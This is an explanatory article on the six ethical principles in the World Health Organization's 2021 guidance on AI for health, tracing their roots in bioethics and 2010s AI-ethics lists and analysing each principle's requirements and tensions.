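# The six ethical principles of the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health

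## From medical ethics to a WHO list of principles, 1979 to early 2021

"Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health", a guidance document from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, sets out six ethical principles for anyone who designs, buys, regulates or uses artificial intelligence (AI) in health care, from software that reads X-rays to models that forecast epidemics. WHO (2021) announced it on 28 June 2021 as the organisation's first global report on AI in health. WHO wrote the guidance mainly for health ministries, and it has no legal force of its own. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which ran a focus group on AI for health jointly with WHO, republished the text with small changes a year later as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022).

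The six principles draw on the medical ethics of the 1970s and on the general lists of AI principles that governments, companies and charities published in the 2010s.

### Principles in medical ethics

In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They proposed that clinicians and researchers could reason about hard cases from four principles, without first agreeing on a complete moral theory. A utilitarian and a Catholic may disagree about why it is wrong to injure a patient needlessly, but both accept that it is wrong. Each principle states a general duty that holds unless a duty of equal or greater weight stands against it in the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress took that idea from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. (A footnote in ITU's edition credits them with adding autonomy to Ross's three other principles. That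 compresses the history: Ross's list of duties was longer, and included gratitude and keeping promises.)

The first of the four principles of bioethics is respect for autonomy, which means that people should make their own informed decisions about their bodies and lives. A surgeon respects autonomy by accepting a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even if the patient may die. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm, which a doctor observes by checking for a penicillin allergy before prescribing penicillin. Beneficence is the duty to do good, for instance by treating a patient's pain after an operation even when untreated pain would cause no lasting injury. Justice concerns fair treatment and the fair distribution of resources. A hospital follows this principle when it offers its last intensive-care bed based on medical need rather than wealth.

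A surgeon can't decide what to do in a particular case from these principles alone. Beauchamp and Childress used two operations to get from a principle to a decision. One is specification, which turns a general principle into a more definite duty for a particular kind of case. "Respect autonomy" becomes "before elective surgery, explain the risks and the alternatives and obtain the patient's consent", and then "in an emergency, if the patient is unconscious and no one can speak for them, operate without it". Each step adds detail about who must do what and when, and the narrower rule must still serve the reason for the broader one.

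Balancing means deciding which principle should prevail when two conflict. For example, a patient with infectious tuberculosis may refuse to stay in isolation. Respect for autonomy favours letting the patient leave, but the duty to prevent harm to others favours keeping the patient in. If the hospital decides on isolation, it should still give weight to the patient's autonomy by making the isolation as short and mild as safety permits. The four principles are not ranked, so two careful people can balance the same case differently. WHO did not claim to have solved this problem. It wrote of its own principles that several considerations often apply at once and "require weighing up and balancing". In ITU's edition, it asked for a decision-making process that the people affected would regard as fair and legitimate.

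### The AI ethics lists of the 2010s

Many organizations published general principles for AI in the late 2010s. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, issued its Asilomar principles in 2017. Google and the software company SAP published theirs in 2018. In May 2019 the 36 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 governments endorsed principles drawn from it a month later. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 people to write guidelines for "trustworthy" AI. WHO put the total at about 100 proposals in ten years.

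The most useful overview of this material is a 2019 review in *Artificial Intelligence* by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, three researchers at ETH Zurich. No database of such guidelines existed, so they built a collection by hand. They found 27 usable documents through four web pages that already gathered links to AI guidelines, then 28 more through six Google searches, following each as far as the 200th result. The references in those documents led to another 17. They also added 12 that appeared during the analysis, up to 23 April 2019, for a total of 84.

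One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, and two researchers sorted the tags into eleven ethical categories. The counts below show how many documents Jobin and colleagues found each category in.

| Principle | Documents, of 84 | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equity, non-discrimination, access, redress |
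| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, social good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

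No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half, which the study interprets as a convergence. Readers who come from medicine may find it odd that autonomy, a founding concern of modern medical ethics, appears in only 34. This may be partly because the study counts privacy separately, so a guideline that discussed people's control over their data, but no other kind of choice, could be counted under privacy and not under autonomy. The study also counts a passing reference the same as a chapter. WHO's guidance describes what is almost certainly this study, but mistakenly lists privacy among the "under-represented" principles, although it appears in 47 of the 84 documents.

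The documents used the same words but often disagreed about what they meant. Calls for transparency variously meant that developers should disclose source code, a system's limitations or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. The documents also differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or "industry" should be held accountable. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should come first and how to resolve conflicts between them. For example, they noted that developers may need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias from a system, yet people who gain more control over their data may decline to supply it. In bioethical terms, the lists specified their principles too little and gave very little guidance on balancing them.

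The collection was also geographically lopsided, with 20 documents from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, and none from an African or South American country acting on its own. The researchers read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and acknowledged that their collection probably leaned towards English. The search may therefore have exaggerated the gap, but the gap is probably real.

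### Why WHO wanted a list for health

WHO's experts therefore already had many principles to draw on, but they had to decide whether medicine needed its own. Their strongest reason for a separate list was the relationship between patient and clinician. Patients depend on health workers to tell them what is wrong, what is likely to happen and which treatments are worth having, and this dependence gives health workers special duties to them. WHO argued that if a hospital uses software for some of these tasks, the programmers who build it should take on the same duties. A list that also covered bank loans and driverless cars would be unlikely to include this point.

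Other reasons were more practical. Most countries had no law on AI in health care, and health data crosses borders. Apps for mental health were reaching people through schools, employers and social media, outside any regulated clinic. WHO also feared that separate bodies would keep issuing contradictory guidelines, and wanted a harmonised text to prevent this. That argument was already in the draft guidance by late 2020, and the draft became WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021).

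WHO accepted that many of the ethical problems were old, since computers had helped with diagnosis for decades. The draft traces AI in medicine back more than 60 years, through early diagnostic programs such as MYCIN.

WHO's list seems to have been the first set of AI principles meant for the whole of health care in every country. WHO claimed that nobody had yet proposed principles for AI in health for adoption worldwide. Goodman, Litewka and colleagues (2023), in *Global health and big data*, likewise call the six the first principles aimed at health AI "with international scope". They are insiders, since Kenneth Goodman sat on the expert group and three of the co-authors worked on the guidance for WHO. Britain's National Health Service had already published a code with ten principles in 2019. At least five of the 84 documents in the Zurich review also deal with medicine. One of them, a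 joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, is international but covers only that specialty.

### How WHO made the list

The work began with a two-day consultation in Miami on 12 and 13 October 2017, which WHO organised with the University of Miami's bioethics institute. WHO's report of the meeting, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence for Achieving Universal Health Coverage* (2018), records about 30 participants from universities, governments, industry and international organisations. They spent more time on data than on algorithms. Effy Vayena, who co-wrote the Zurich review, argued that people should think about controlling their health data rather than owning it. One speaker described a hospital organisation that had released more than a million medical records to a technology company without telling the patients. Another, Calvin Ho of the National University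 of Singapore, said that many of these issues would count as a luxury in a number of countries.

Tuberculosis also came up in a session on digital tools that record whether patients take their medicine. Andreas Reis and Ernesto Jaramillo of WHO replied that patients have long had to accept some sacrifices to protect others from infection, but that someone still had to decide who may see the data.

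The participants suggested that WHO collect case studies, pay attention to the needs of poorer countries and prepare guidance for governments on big data and AI in health. Their recommendations did not include a list of principles, although the organisers had said they wanted the meeting to inform future principles.

Nearly two years later, in September 2019, the Director-General of WHO appointed the WHO Expert Group on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health, according to WHO. The group was at work by 4 October 2019, when Yi Zeng, a member from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a presentation that WHO later cited in its account of Chinese AI principles. Another meeting, on 6 March 2020, included a talk on wearable devices. The COVID-19 pandemic then interrupted the schedule, and during 2020 members also prepared interim WHO guidance on phone apps for contact tracing.

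Vayena co-chaired the expert group with Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics. Rohit Malpani, a WHO consultant, was the lead writer, and Reis and Sameer Pujari ran the project inside the organisation. The guidance gives the group's size as 20, but the acknowledgements in ITU's edition name 21 people, including bioethicists, lawyers, computer scientists and a digital rights advocate from Chile. Five of the 21 worked in Africa or South America, the regions missing from the Zurich collection. At least four, including Vayena and Goodman, had been in Miami.

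None of the group's 21 members gave a company as their affiliation. Goodman and colleagues describe the group as drawing on industry, but they may have been including the observers, speakers and outside reviewers. Eight observers attended, from organisations including UNESCO, the OECD, the US Food and Drug Administration, the drug company Takeda and Amnesty International's technology programme. Google, Tencent and Médecins Sans Frontières each sent a speaker to the expert meetings. The 27 outside reviewers included three people from Privacy International, two from the digital rights organisation Access Now, and one from ADA Health, a company that makes a symptom checker. These lists show whom WHO consulted, but not whose comments changed the text.

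WHO circulated the draft to its joint focus group with ITU, asked for early comments by 30 November 2020 and brought it to an online meeting on 27–29 January 2021. The draft included checklists for developers, health ministries and health-care providers, and WHO particularly wanted programmers to comment on the one for developers. It also invited the focus group's topic leaders to try the principles and checklists on their own documents. In the draft, the principles come after the long discussion of ethical challenges, but the published guidance moved them before it.

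Sources disagree about how long the guidance took to develop. WHO describes eighteen months of deliberation, while *WHO issues first global report on Artificial Intelligence in health* (2021), a news item from TU Delft, one member's university, reports two years of consultations. The starting date probably explains the difference. The group was appointed in September 2019, 21 months before publication, which rounds up to two years. Goodman and colleagues date an "18-month process" from a commitment that WHO made in 2020, and 18 months before publication was the very end of 2019. This is an inference from the dates, and the eighteen months could equally run from the first meetings in October 2019 to a finished text in the spring of 2021.

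The expert group agreed on the principles by consensus. In the order in which WHO published them, with the main idea of each in brackets, they are:

1. Protect human autonomy (people stay in control of medical decisions)
2. Promote human well-being and safety and the public interest (systems are safe and accurate, and someone keeps checking them)
3. Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility (people can find out how developers built a system and how it works)
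4. Foster responsibility and accountability (patients can get redress when a system harms them)
5. Ensure inclusiveness and equity (systems are widely available and work equally well for different groups)
6. Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable (systems meet local needs, and health services can keep them running)

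## What each of the six principles requires

WHO defines an ethical principle as a statement of a duty or responsibility in developing, deploying and assessing AI for health. The duties fall mainly on developers, hospitals and governments, although WHO often wrote that something should happen without saying who should do it. The draft that WHO took to ITU in January 2021 had the same six principles in the same order. WHO revised much of the wording before publication, and some revisions changed what a principle requires.

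### 1. Protect human autonomy

WHO is concerned that adopting AI can move decisions from people to machines. In ITU's edition of the final text, the principle is that humans should remain "in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". In WHO's examples, clinicians could decide whether to use a system for a particular decision and how much discretion to keep, and developers could build systems that rank several options instead of presenting one. Clinicians should be able to override the output, and any machine autonomy should be "intrinsically reversible".

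WHO also accepted that the amount of human oversight may depend on the risks, as long as the oversight is always "meaningful". This is hard to reconcile with full control. Suppose a hospital lets software clear the lowest-risk chest X-rays without a radiologist looking at them. The hospital can check a sample and switch the software off, but nobody controls the decision about any individual X-ray. If full control means that a person must approve every medical decision, the hospital has broken the rule, and risk can affect only how closely that person looks. If it means that people choose which decisions to delegate and can take them back, the hospital has complied. The looser reading fits WHO's examples better, but it makes "full control" an overstatement.

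An editing slip may have made this passage harder to follow. In the draft, oversight was to "track human values and moral considerations". The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, a member of the expert group, had used "tracking" in earlier work with Filippo Santoni de Sio to mean that a machine's behaviour responds to human reasons. The final wording is "monitoring of human values", which can be read to mean that someone should watch over the values themselves.

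Clinicians who can no longer do a task alone also gain little from the power to override an AI system. Elsewhere in the draft, WHO cited a warning from Sweden's National Council on Medical Ethics that dependence on AI could erode independent judgement. In the worst case, staff would not know what to do when a system failed.

The principle also covers patients' control over their own care and data. Governments should pass and enforce data protection laws, and companies, programmers and database creators should respect them. These laws should keep records confidential while making it easy for people to see, move and share their own data. Nobody should use AI to experiment on patients or manipulate them without valid consent. Patients' consent should also cover clinicians' use of machine learning for a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment plan.

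WHO strengthened the rules on consent after the draft. It added that patients who refuse must not lose essential services, and that neither governments nor private parties should offer extra inducements to patients who agree. A dialysis patient who would lose treatment by refusing, for example, is not free to refuse. But honouring refusals could be expensive, because a hospital that relies on software to read its scans would have to pay for a person to read them instead.

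### 2. Promote human well-being and safety and the public interest

The draft called this principle "Promoting human well-being and the public interest". WHO later added safety to the title, which made it more accurate, because almost all of the text is about safety. AI systems should meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy "before deployment", a phrase WHO also added after the draft. Without it, a company could argue that it was free to sell a diagnostic tool first and gather the evidence from its first patients.

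After deployment, funders, developers and users have a duty to keep measuring how well the system performs and whether it harms individual patients or groups. The draft placed this duty only on developers and users. Adding funders makes sense because they can refuse to pay for a project without a monitoring budget.

WHO also wrote that the use of AI should not result in "any mental or physical harm". No diagnostic test could meet this standard, since even a good one sometimes frightens healthy people with a false alarm. Earlier in the chapter, WHO asked for risks to be minimised and balanced against expected benefits, which is probably what it meant here too.

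The most specific passage concerns diagnoses that patients cannot act on. For example, a phone app might detect signs of kidney failure in someone who lives a day's travel from the nearest dialysis machine and could not afford treatment. A doctor who comes across a serious finding may have a duty to warn the patient. But the warning may distress this patient without helping, and may lead to stigma if neighbours or an employer hear of it. WHO asked for a careful balance and for safeguards against discrimination. It did not say when a developer should hold back a result, or whether patients should be able to choose in advance.

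The term "public interest" appears in the principle's title but not in the two paragraphs below it. WHO came closest to explaining it under the sixth principle, which refers to the public interest in protecting and promoting health. Leaving the term undefined matters because the public interest can conflict with consent. In its chapter on data governance, the draft suggested that governments might waive consent when the use of health data would clearly benefit public health. A ministry that read only the principles would not know how to weigh that benefit against a patient's refusal.

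### 3. Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility

WHO wrote that AI should be intelligible to developers, users and regulators. It proposed to achieve this through transparency and explainability.

Transparency means publishing or documenting enough about a system for others to debate, check and audit it. The information should cover the system's assumptions and limitations, its operating protocols, how the developers collected, processed and labelled the data, and how they built the model. Hospitals and public health agencies should also regularly publish how they decided to adopt a system, what they use it for, its known limitations and how they will evaluate it. WHO argued that evaluators need this information to find errors and regulators need it for proper oversight.

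The draft required developers to publish information about a technology before deployment. The final text requires this before "the design and deployment" of the technology, so that the public can debate its design as well as its use. This gives the public a larger role, but developers cannot publish everything on WHO's list that early. A hospital can announce that it wants software to predict which patients will miss appointments, and people can object, but nobody can describe the labelling of a dataset that does not exist yet. In practice, developers would have to publish in stages, which fits WHO's request for regular updates after approval.

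WHO put testing under this principle too. The draft called for tests in "real-world settings", and the final text calls for tests in the settings where people will use the technology. A trial in a Boston hospital might have satisfied the draft, but the final wording would require separate evidence for a clinic in Kampala. Tests should be regular, independently overseen, and broad enough to show differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. An overall score can hide such differences. For example, a system that is right for 97% of 900 patients from a majority group but only 70% of 100 patients from a minority group is 94.3% accurate overall.

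The duty to explain is weaker, because a system need only be explainable "to the extent possible". The explanation should also suit the person who needs it. An engineer may want to know which inputs drove a prediction, while a patient may want to know whether a different blood pressure reading would have changed the advice. WHO acknowledged that there may be a trade-off between full explainability and accuracy. A doctor can work through a five-question risk score by hand, but not a neural network with millions of parameters.

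WHO did not say which should take priority. But under the fourth principle, institutions must take responsibility for their algorithms' decisions even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms produced them. WHO therefore seems to allow hospitals to use systems that nobody can fully explain, provided the hospitals have tested them well. People disagree about whether explainability should be a principle at all.

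### 4. Foster responsibility and accountability

People are responsible for making sure that an AI system can perform its tasks and that the conditions are right. Health workers therefore need a clear description of what the system can do and when it works well.

One way to secure this responsibility is through what WHO calls "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system at set points of human supervision, both during development and after hospitals start using it. Professionals, patients and designers choose those points together. The aim is to keep a learning system medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible. WHO says regulators or other supervisory authorities should ultimately validate this work.

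"Human warranty" is a literal translation of the French *garantie humaine*. An interview with David Gruson, *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*, credits him with originating the idea. He also promoted it in parliament, where he gave evidence on the bioethics bill as founder of the Ethik-IA initiative (Assemblée nationale, 2019). Gruson was one of the eight observers of WHO's expert group, which probably explains how the French proposal reached the guidance. The French law that WHO dated to 2019 was still a bill that year. France adopted it in August 2021, several weeks after WHO published the guidance.

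The French law is narrower than WHO's description. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, a health professional who decides to use a medical device with AI must inform the patient, and needs access to the patient's data and the results. The panels WHO had in mind are closer to those in a labelling scheme that Ethik-IA later launched with AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* describes panels of suppliers, users and patient representatives who review cases afterwards. A student thesis, *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, concluded from interviews with seven AI designers and health professionals that human warranty was necessary but did not settle questions of responsibility. Seven interviews are thin evidence, but the conclusion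 is plausible, because a panel can discover that a system made a mistake without deciding who should compensate the patient.

The draft stated that when something went wrong, "someone must be accountable". The final text says "there should be accountability", which no longer requires any particular person or company to answer for the harm. People harmed by an algorithmic decision should still be able to question it and obtain prompt redress from governments and from the companies that deploy AI. WHO also added rehabilitation and restitution to the draft's list of remedies, which already included compensation, sanctions and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. The additions bring the list close to the forms of reparation that the UN General Assembly set out in 2005 for victims of gross human rights violations.

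Redress is difficult when many people contributed to the harm. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound while a patient gets worse, the developer may blame the hospital's poor data, the hospital may blame the developer's model, and the nurse may point out that there was no alarm. The law can make redress even harder, because a manufacturer that has given a doctor adequate warnings can sometimes escape liability on the ground that the doctor's later decision broke the chain of causation. WHO proposes collective responsibility, also called "faultless responsibility", in which everyone involved in developing and deploying the system is responsible, regardless of what they intended or could control.

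This seems unfair to the nurse, who did not choose the alarm and could not inspect it. People ordinarily deserve blame only for what they could have prevented. WHO argues that collective responsibility avoids a situation where "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". If the developer and the hospital both expect to answer for any harm, the developer has a reason to ask about the hospital's data, and the hospital has a reason to demand test results. This is a good argument for holding organisations responsible, since they can investigate their suppliers, refuse to buy and take out insurance. It is a much weaker argument for holding the nurse responsible, who might respond by always ignoring the alarm or always calling a doctor.

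Collective responsibility is easier to defend if it means compensating people for harm without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The draft's chapter on liability gives several precedents. Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was not negligent. Some schemes compensate people for vaccine injuries without assigning fault. In New Zealand, patients with medical injuries receive government-funded compensation and give up the right to sue for damages, except in rare cases of reckless conduct. Developers of medical AI could buy insurance or pay into a fund. It seems fair to ask this of a company that profits from a system. Sanctions against someone who could not have prevented the harm are much harder to justify, and WHO did not separate compensation from sanctions.

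WHO also wanted accountability processes to identify the relative roles of manufacturers and clinical users, which is hard to reconcile with a model of responsibility that ignores who had control. A court or fund could do both by compensating the patient first and then dividing the cost according to their roles. Patients in poorer countries would benefit most from this order because, according to the draft, going to court there is often too slow or expensive, and the developer may have no presence in the country where the harm occurred.

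### 5. Ensure inclusiveness and equity

WHO wanted AI to be available as widely as appropriate, whatever people's age, gender, income or ability. Systems should work with the devices and networks of poorer countries, and developers and vendors should allow for different languages and forms of communication. Industry and governments should try to keep the digital divide from widening. Companies, regulators and health systems should hire people from diverse backgrounds, and patients and health workers should help design and evaluate the systems that affect them. After the draft, WHO added that open-source software could make it easier to participate, although this would mostly help researchers and local developers because few patients read code.

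A smaller revision, which may have been an accident, removed the word "effective" from the draft's call to share AI widely "like any other effective technology". The word matters because a poor country gains nothing from wide access to a tool that does not work.

AI systems should also be free of bias. WHO gives the example of a system for diagnosing skin cancer that was trained on data from patients of one skin colour and is less accurate for everyone else. WHO suggested oversampling, or collecting more data from a group than its share of the population would supply. If a minority makes up 2% of a country, a random sample of 10,000 patients will include only about 200 of its members. A developer could recruit 2,000 instead, to give the system enough examples to perform equally well for that group.

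Oversampling cannot correct inaccurate data. Training data without sampling bias can still be wrong, although WHO wrote that such data are "therefore accurate, complete and diverse". If doctors have long underdiagnosed heart disease in women, software trained on a perfectly representative set of their records will still underdiagnose it.

WHO also strengthened its wording on power disparities. In the draft, it asked only that AI "not exacerbate" disparities between patients and health-care providers, or between the companies that make AI and the people who rely on it. Under the final text, AI should "minimize inevitable power disparities". A symptom checker that leaves patients as dependent on their doctors as before would satisfy the draft but might not satisfy the final text. WHO's main practical suggestion is to give patients the knowledge and skills, including some knowledge of information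 technology, to understand their own health and talk to their doctors.

The other change about power is harder to reconcile with the rest of the list. The draft recommended that public agencies have "access to" the data that private health-care providers collect, and WHO changed this to "control over" in the final text. But under the first principle, data protection laws should establish patients' control over their data. If a patient wants a private clinic to delete a record and the health ministry wants to keep it for planning, they cannot both have the final say. WHO added that agencies and providers should define their shared responsibilities, but did not mention patients in that sentence.

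### 6. Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable

Designers, developers and users should keep checking whether a system meets people's needs and expectations where they use it. This overlaps with the monitoring required by the second principle, but a safe system can still be unresponsive, for instance if it gives correct advice in a language that few patients speak. The draft already asked institutions to have a process for resolving such problems. WHO added that the solution "may include terminating use of the technology". Hospitals need the reminder because they may be reluctant to switch off a system they have paid for and reorganised their work around. They may also no longer have the staff who used to do the work.

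Under the sustainability principle, developers should design systems to use less energy and have a smaller ecological footprint, though WHO set no target. Governments and companies should train health workers to adapt to AI and prepare for possible job losses from automating routine tasks. Health systems should introduce AI only if they can fully integrate and sustain it. WHO observed that new technologies in poorer health systems too often go unused or unrepaired, which wastes money that could have paid for proven treatments.

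If health ministries applied this last condition strictly, it would conflict with the fifth principle. A rural clinic with unreliable electricity and no budget for software updates may be unable to sustain an AI system, yet may need one most. The draft's chapter on liability mentions places with no staff or laboratories to diagnose patients, where an AI diagnostic may be the only way to get a timely diagnosis. WHO did not say whether a tool that will probably work for two years and then fail is better than none.

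### How much force the principles have

Goodman and colleagues wrote that "principles alone do not provide guidance". They expected organisations to adapt or add to the list, and thought doing so would be useful in itself. But a health ministry needs to know how strongly WHO recommends each duty, and the verbs that show this changed considerably between the draft and ITU's edition.

| Duty | Draft | Final text |
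|---|---|---|
| Humans keep full control of medical decisions | must | should |
| Systems meet requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy | must | should |
| Developers avoid sampling bias in training data | must | should |
| Auditing a system is possible | must | must |
| Redress includes compensation | can | should |
| Governments ban or restrict uses that violate human rights | may | should |

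Most of the verbs, whether stronger or weaker before, became "should", the usual verb for a recommendation. The change to the sentence about bans was probably deliberate and not just an editor standardising the text, because "may" and "can" survive in other parts of the chapter. The change mattered because governments already had the power to ban harmful technologies, so telling them that they "may" do so asked nothing of them.

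WHO recommends that governments ban or restrict AI that violates human rights, does not conform to other principles or regulations, or would be introduced in an unprepared or otherwise inappropriate setting, such as a country without data protection laws or with inadequate regulation. ITU's edition counts over 100 countries with data protection laws, which leaves dozens without. Taken literally, the recommendation means those governments should restrict medical AI until they pass such laws. The guidance is not legally binding, but a government that lets AI violate a right protected by a human rights treaty it has ratified breaks a legal obligation.

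## How the six compare with the four principles of bioethics

WHO presented the six principles as what the four principles of bioethics require of people who build, buy or use AI, not as a replacement for the four. It gave a justification in several steps.

### WHO's justification

WHO started from human dignity and the inherent worth of humans, which it called "the central values upon which all other ethical principles rest". It then listed four basic requirements, which are the four principles of bioethics in slightly different words. WHO considered these requirements "noncontroversial" and wrote that its six principles are grounded in them.

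WHO did not define dignity in its chapter on the principles. A glossary from the Global Health Training Centre describes it as a term for human worth that often marks a minimum level of respect and care. Dignity matters most in a later chapter of ITU's edition, on software that allocates treatment. A system built to maximise a population's health might spend most of the budget on keeping healthy people healthy, and WHO warned that designing for efficiency could compromise dignity. But WHO's fairness requirement already rules out neglecting any person or group, so it is hard to see what dignity adds. WHO may have put dignity first because UN member states have accepted the term since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Few of the guidelines in the Zurich review mention it.

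The principles can fairly be called "noncontroversial" in the sense that hardly anyone defends needless harm, but people have long argued over what they mean and how much each should count. WHO conceded in a footnote that Beauchamp and Childress's book is "not universally accepted as dispositive". Autonomy is especially contested. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's worry that a purely individual idea of autonomy encourages questionable forms of individualism. They also cite Holm, who argued that Beauchamp and Childress's methods could let autonomy outweigh the other three principles.

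The same footnote traces the other three principles to W. D. Ross, which is right only for nonmaleficence and beneficence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross's five basic duties were keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, gratitude, beneficence and nonmaleficence. Ross's longer, provisional list, given in 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023), does include justice, but there it means giving people happiness in proportion to their merit, so a hospital that followed it would offer its last intensive-care bed to the patient who had lived the morally better life.

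The slip is small, but the duties that WHO left out would have helped its case. Ross's duty of reparation is closer to WHO's demand for redress than anything in the four principles. Ross also based the duty not to lie partly on promise-keeping, because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to say what they think. That is a plausible root for transparency. (Reparation would not support WHO's collective responsibility, though, because Ross meant correcting one's own wrongs.)

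WHO worked through only one derivation, that of privacy. People need privacy to control sensitive information about themselves, which is a matter of autonomy, and losing it can harm them. Privacy is nevertheless part of the first of the six principles rather than a separate one. WHO wrote that the expert group had identified the six as the most appropriate for AI in health, but this does not explain why the group chose them.

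WHO's last step was to connect the principles to human rights law, which is legally binding, unlike the guidance. It wrote that governments, international organisations and private actors are obliged to abide by human rights. This overstates companies' obligations, because human rights treaties generally bind states, and companies usually answer to the national laws that put those treaties into effect. In the next sentence, WHO referred more carefully to companies' responsibility to respect rights.

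A specific legal right can settle a question that the principles leave open. Under the second principle, WHO did not say whether patients could choose in advance not to be told about a disease they have no way of treating. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine, entitles people to know any information collected about their health and protects their wish not to know it. ITU's edition quotes this rule in its discussion of prediction. The treaty binds only the countries that have ratified it. Human rights law is still vague on many other questions about AI, and WHO reported that institutions in the field want new laws and clearer definitions of how existing standards apply.

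### Matching the two lists

WHO did not match its six principles to the four one by one. The closest correspondence is roughly this:

| WHO's principle | Closest of the four | What WHO added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomy | Respect for autonomy | Human control over machines |
| 2. Well-being, safety and the public interest | Beneficence and nonmaleficence | Monitoring of systems in use |
| 3. Transparency, explainability and intelligibility | None, but it serves all four | Publication, testing, explanation |
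| 4. Responsibility and accountability | None | Human warranty, redress, collective responsibility |
| 5. Inclusiveness and equity | Justice | A say in design, limits on companies' power |
| 6. Responsive and sustainable AI | None, though it draws on beneficence and justice | Upkeep, energy use, jobs |

Autonomy means different things in the two lists. In bioethics it is mainly a patient's right against clinicians, who may not operate without consent. WHO kept that right but began with a different concern, that the autonomy of machines should not undermine the autonomy of humans, including doctors as well as patients. WHO's first principle combines what Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, describes as the patient-centred focus of bioethics and the humanity-centred focus of AI ethics.

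Human control over AI can conflict with respect for a patient's autonomy. Suppose that software recommends monitoring a slow-growing prostate tumour and the surgeon would rather remove it. The surgeon can override the software, so a human is in control. But if the patient hears both opinions and prefers monitoring, respect for autonomy requires the surgeon to accept the refusal of surgery, even though the patient has chosen the software's recommendation over the surgeon's. In ITU's edition, WHO wrote that some people may see a doctor's loss of control as a gain for the patient's autonomy, but that patients might instead surrender the decision to the technology, especially if someone tells them it understands their health better than a physician. The traditional rule of respect for autonomy settles the prostate case because a competent patient may refuse surgery for any reason. It would not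 settle the reverse case, in which the patient wants an operation that the software recommends and the surgeon thinks useless, because it has never obliged doctors to provide whatever patients request.

Human control also doesn't protect patients from other people. In 2017 the Argentine province of Salta signed an agreement with Microsoft to use AI to prevent adolescent pregnancy. Maria Paz Canales, the Chilean member of the expert group, wrote a case study of the project for the guidance. The system supposedly predicted pregnancies with 86% accuracy, but local experts found that the data used to test it were almost identical to the data used to train it. The survey behind it also recorded whether the adolescents were pregnant at the time, which could not show who would become pregnant years later. The system made these predictions without the consent of the adolescents or their parents.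 Officials could have stopped using it at any time, so the project would have largely complied with a rule requiring human control over machines.

WHO's second principle merges beneficence and nonmaleficence, which Ross treated as distinct duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave the duty not to harm more weight than the duty to do good, so only a substantial benefit could justify harming someone. ITU's edition mentions DeepMind software for predicting acute kidney failure that raised two false alarms for each correct one. If a false alarm leads to risky treatment, a hospital has to compare the harm to two patients with the benefit to one. WHO calls for balancing risks against benefits but doesn't say whether a harm counts for more than a benefit of the same size.

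Beneficence also gets less space than nonmaleficence. The second principle does not oblige a hospital to adopt a system that would save lives. WHO recognised such a duty later, in its chapter on ethical challenges, where it wrote that doctors may overestimate their own abilities and that refusing to use a well-proven tool could be blameworthy. A ministry that read only the six principles would get a more cautious message than the guidance as a whole supports.

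The fifth principle extends justice from how care is distributed to how the tools are made. The first releases of Apple's health-tracking software had no menstrual cycle tracker, and WHO suggested that this may have been because no women were on the development team. The problem arose when the team decided what to measure, not in how any hospital distributed care.

The third, fourth and sixth principles (transparency, accountability and sustainability) are harder to match to the four because they mostly describe means to other ends. People want transparency so that they can give informed consent, find errors and detect discrimination. They want accountability so that victims receive compensation and companies take care. Sustainability prevents waste, and it prevents harm to people outside the hospital by reducing damage to the climate. Much of this is what bioethicists call specification,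 which here means working out what the four principles require of AI. Calling the results principles makes them harder to overlook, but it may also lead a committee to count the same reason twice, once as safety and again as the transparency that makes a system safe.

### Whether AI needs a principle of explicability

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls made the best-known argument for adding a fifth principle to the four. According to Tamir, they found a large overlap between bioethics and AI ethics, and added "explicability" as a principle specific to AI. It covers intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for what it does). They argued that the other four principles depend on it, because people must understand what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm. People also need to know how the system would make choices to decide sensibly which ones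 to delegate, and who was responsible for a bad outcome to obtain justice.

WHO's list can be read as a version of the four principles of bioethics plus a fifth, explicability. On this reading, beneficence and nonmaleficence merge into one principle, explicability splits into intelligibility and accountability, and responsiveness and sustainability together form the sixth. WHO did not describe its list this way, but the two lists match closely.

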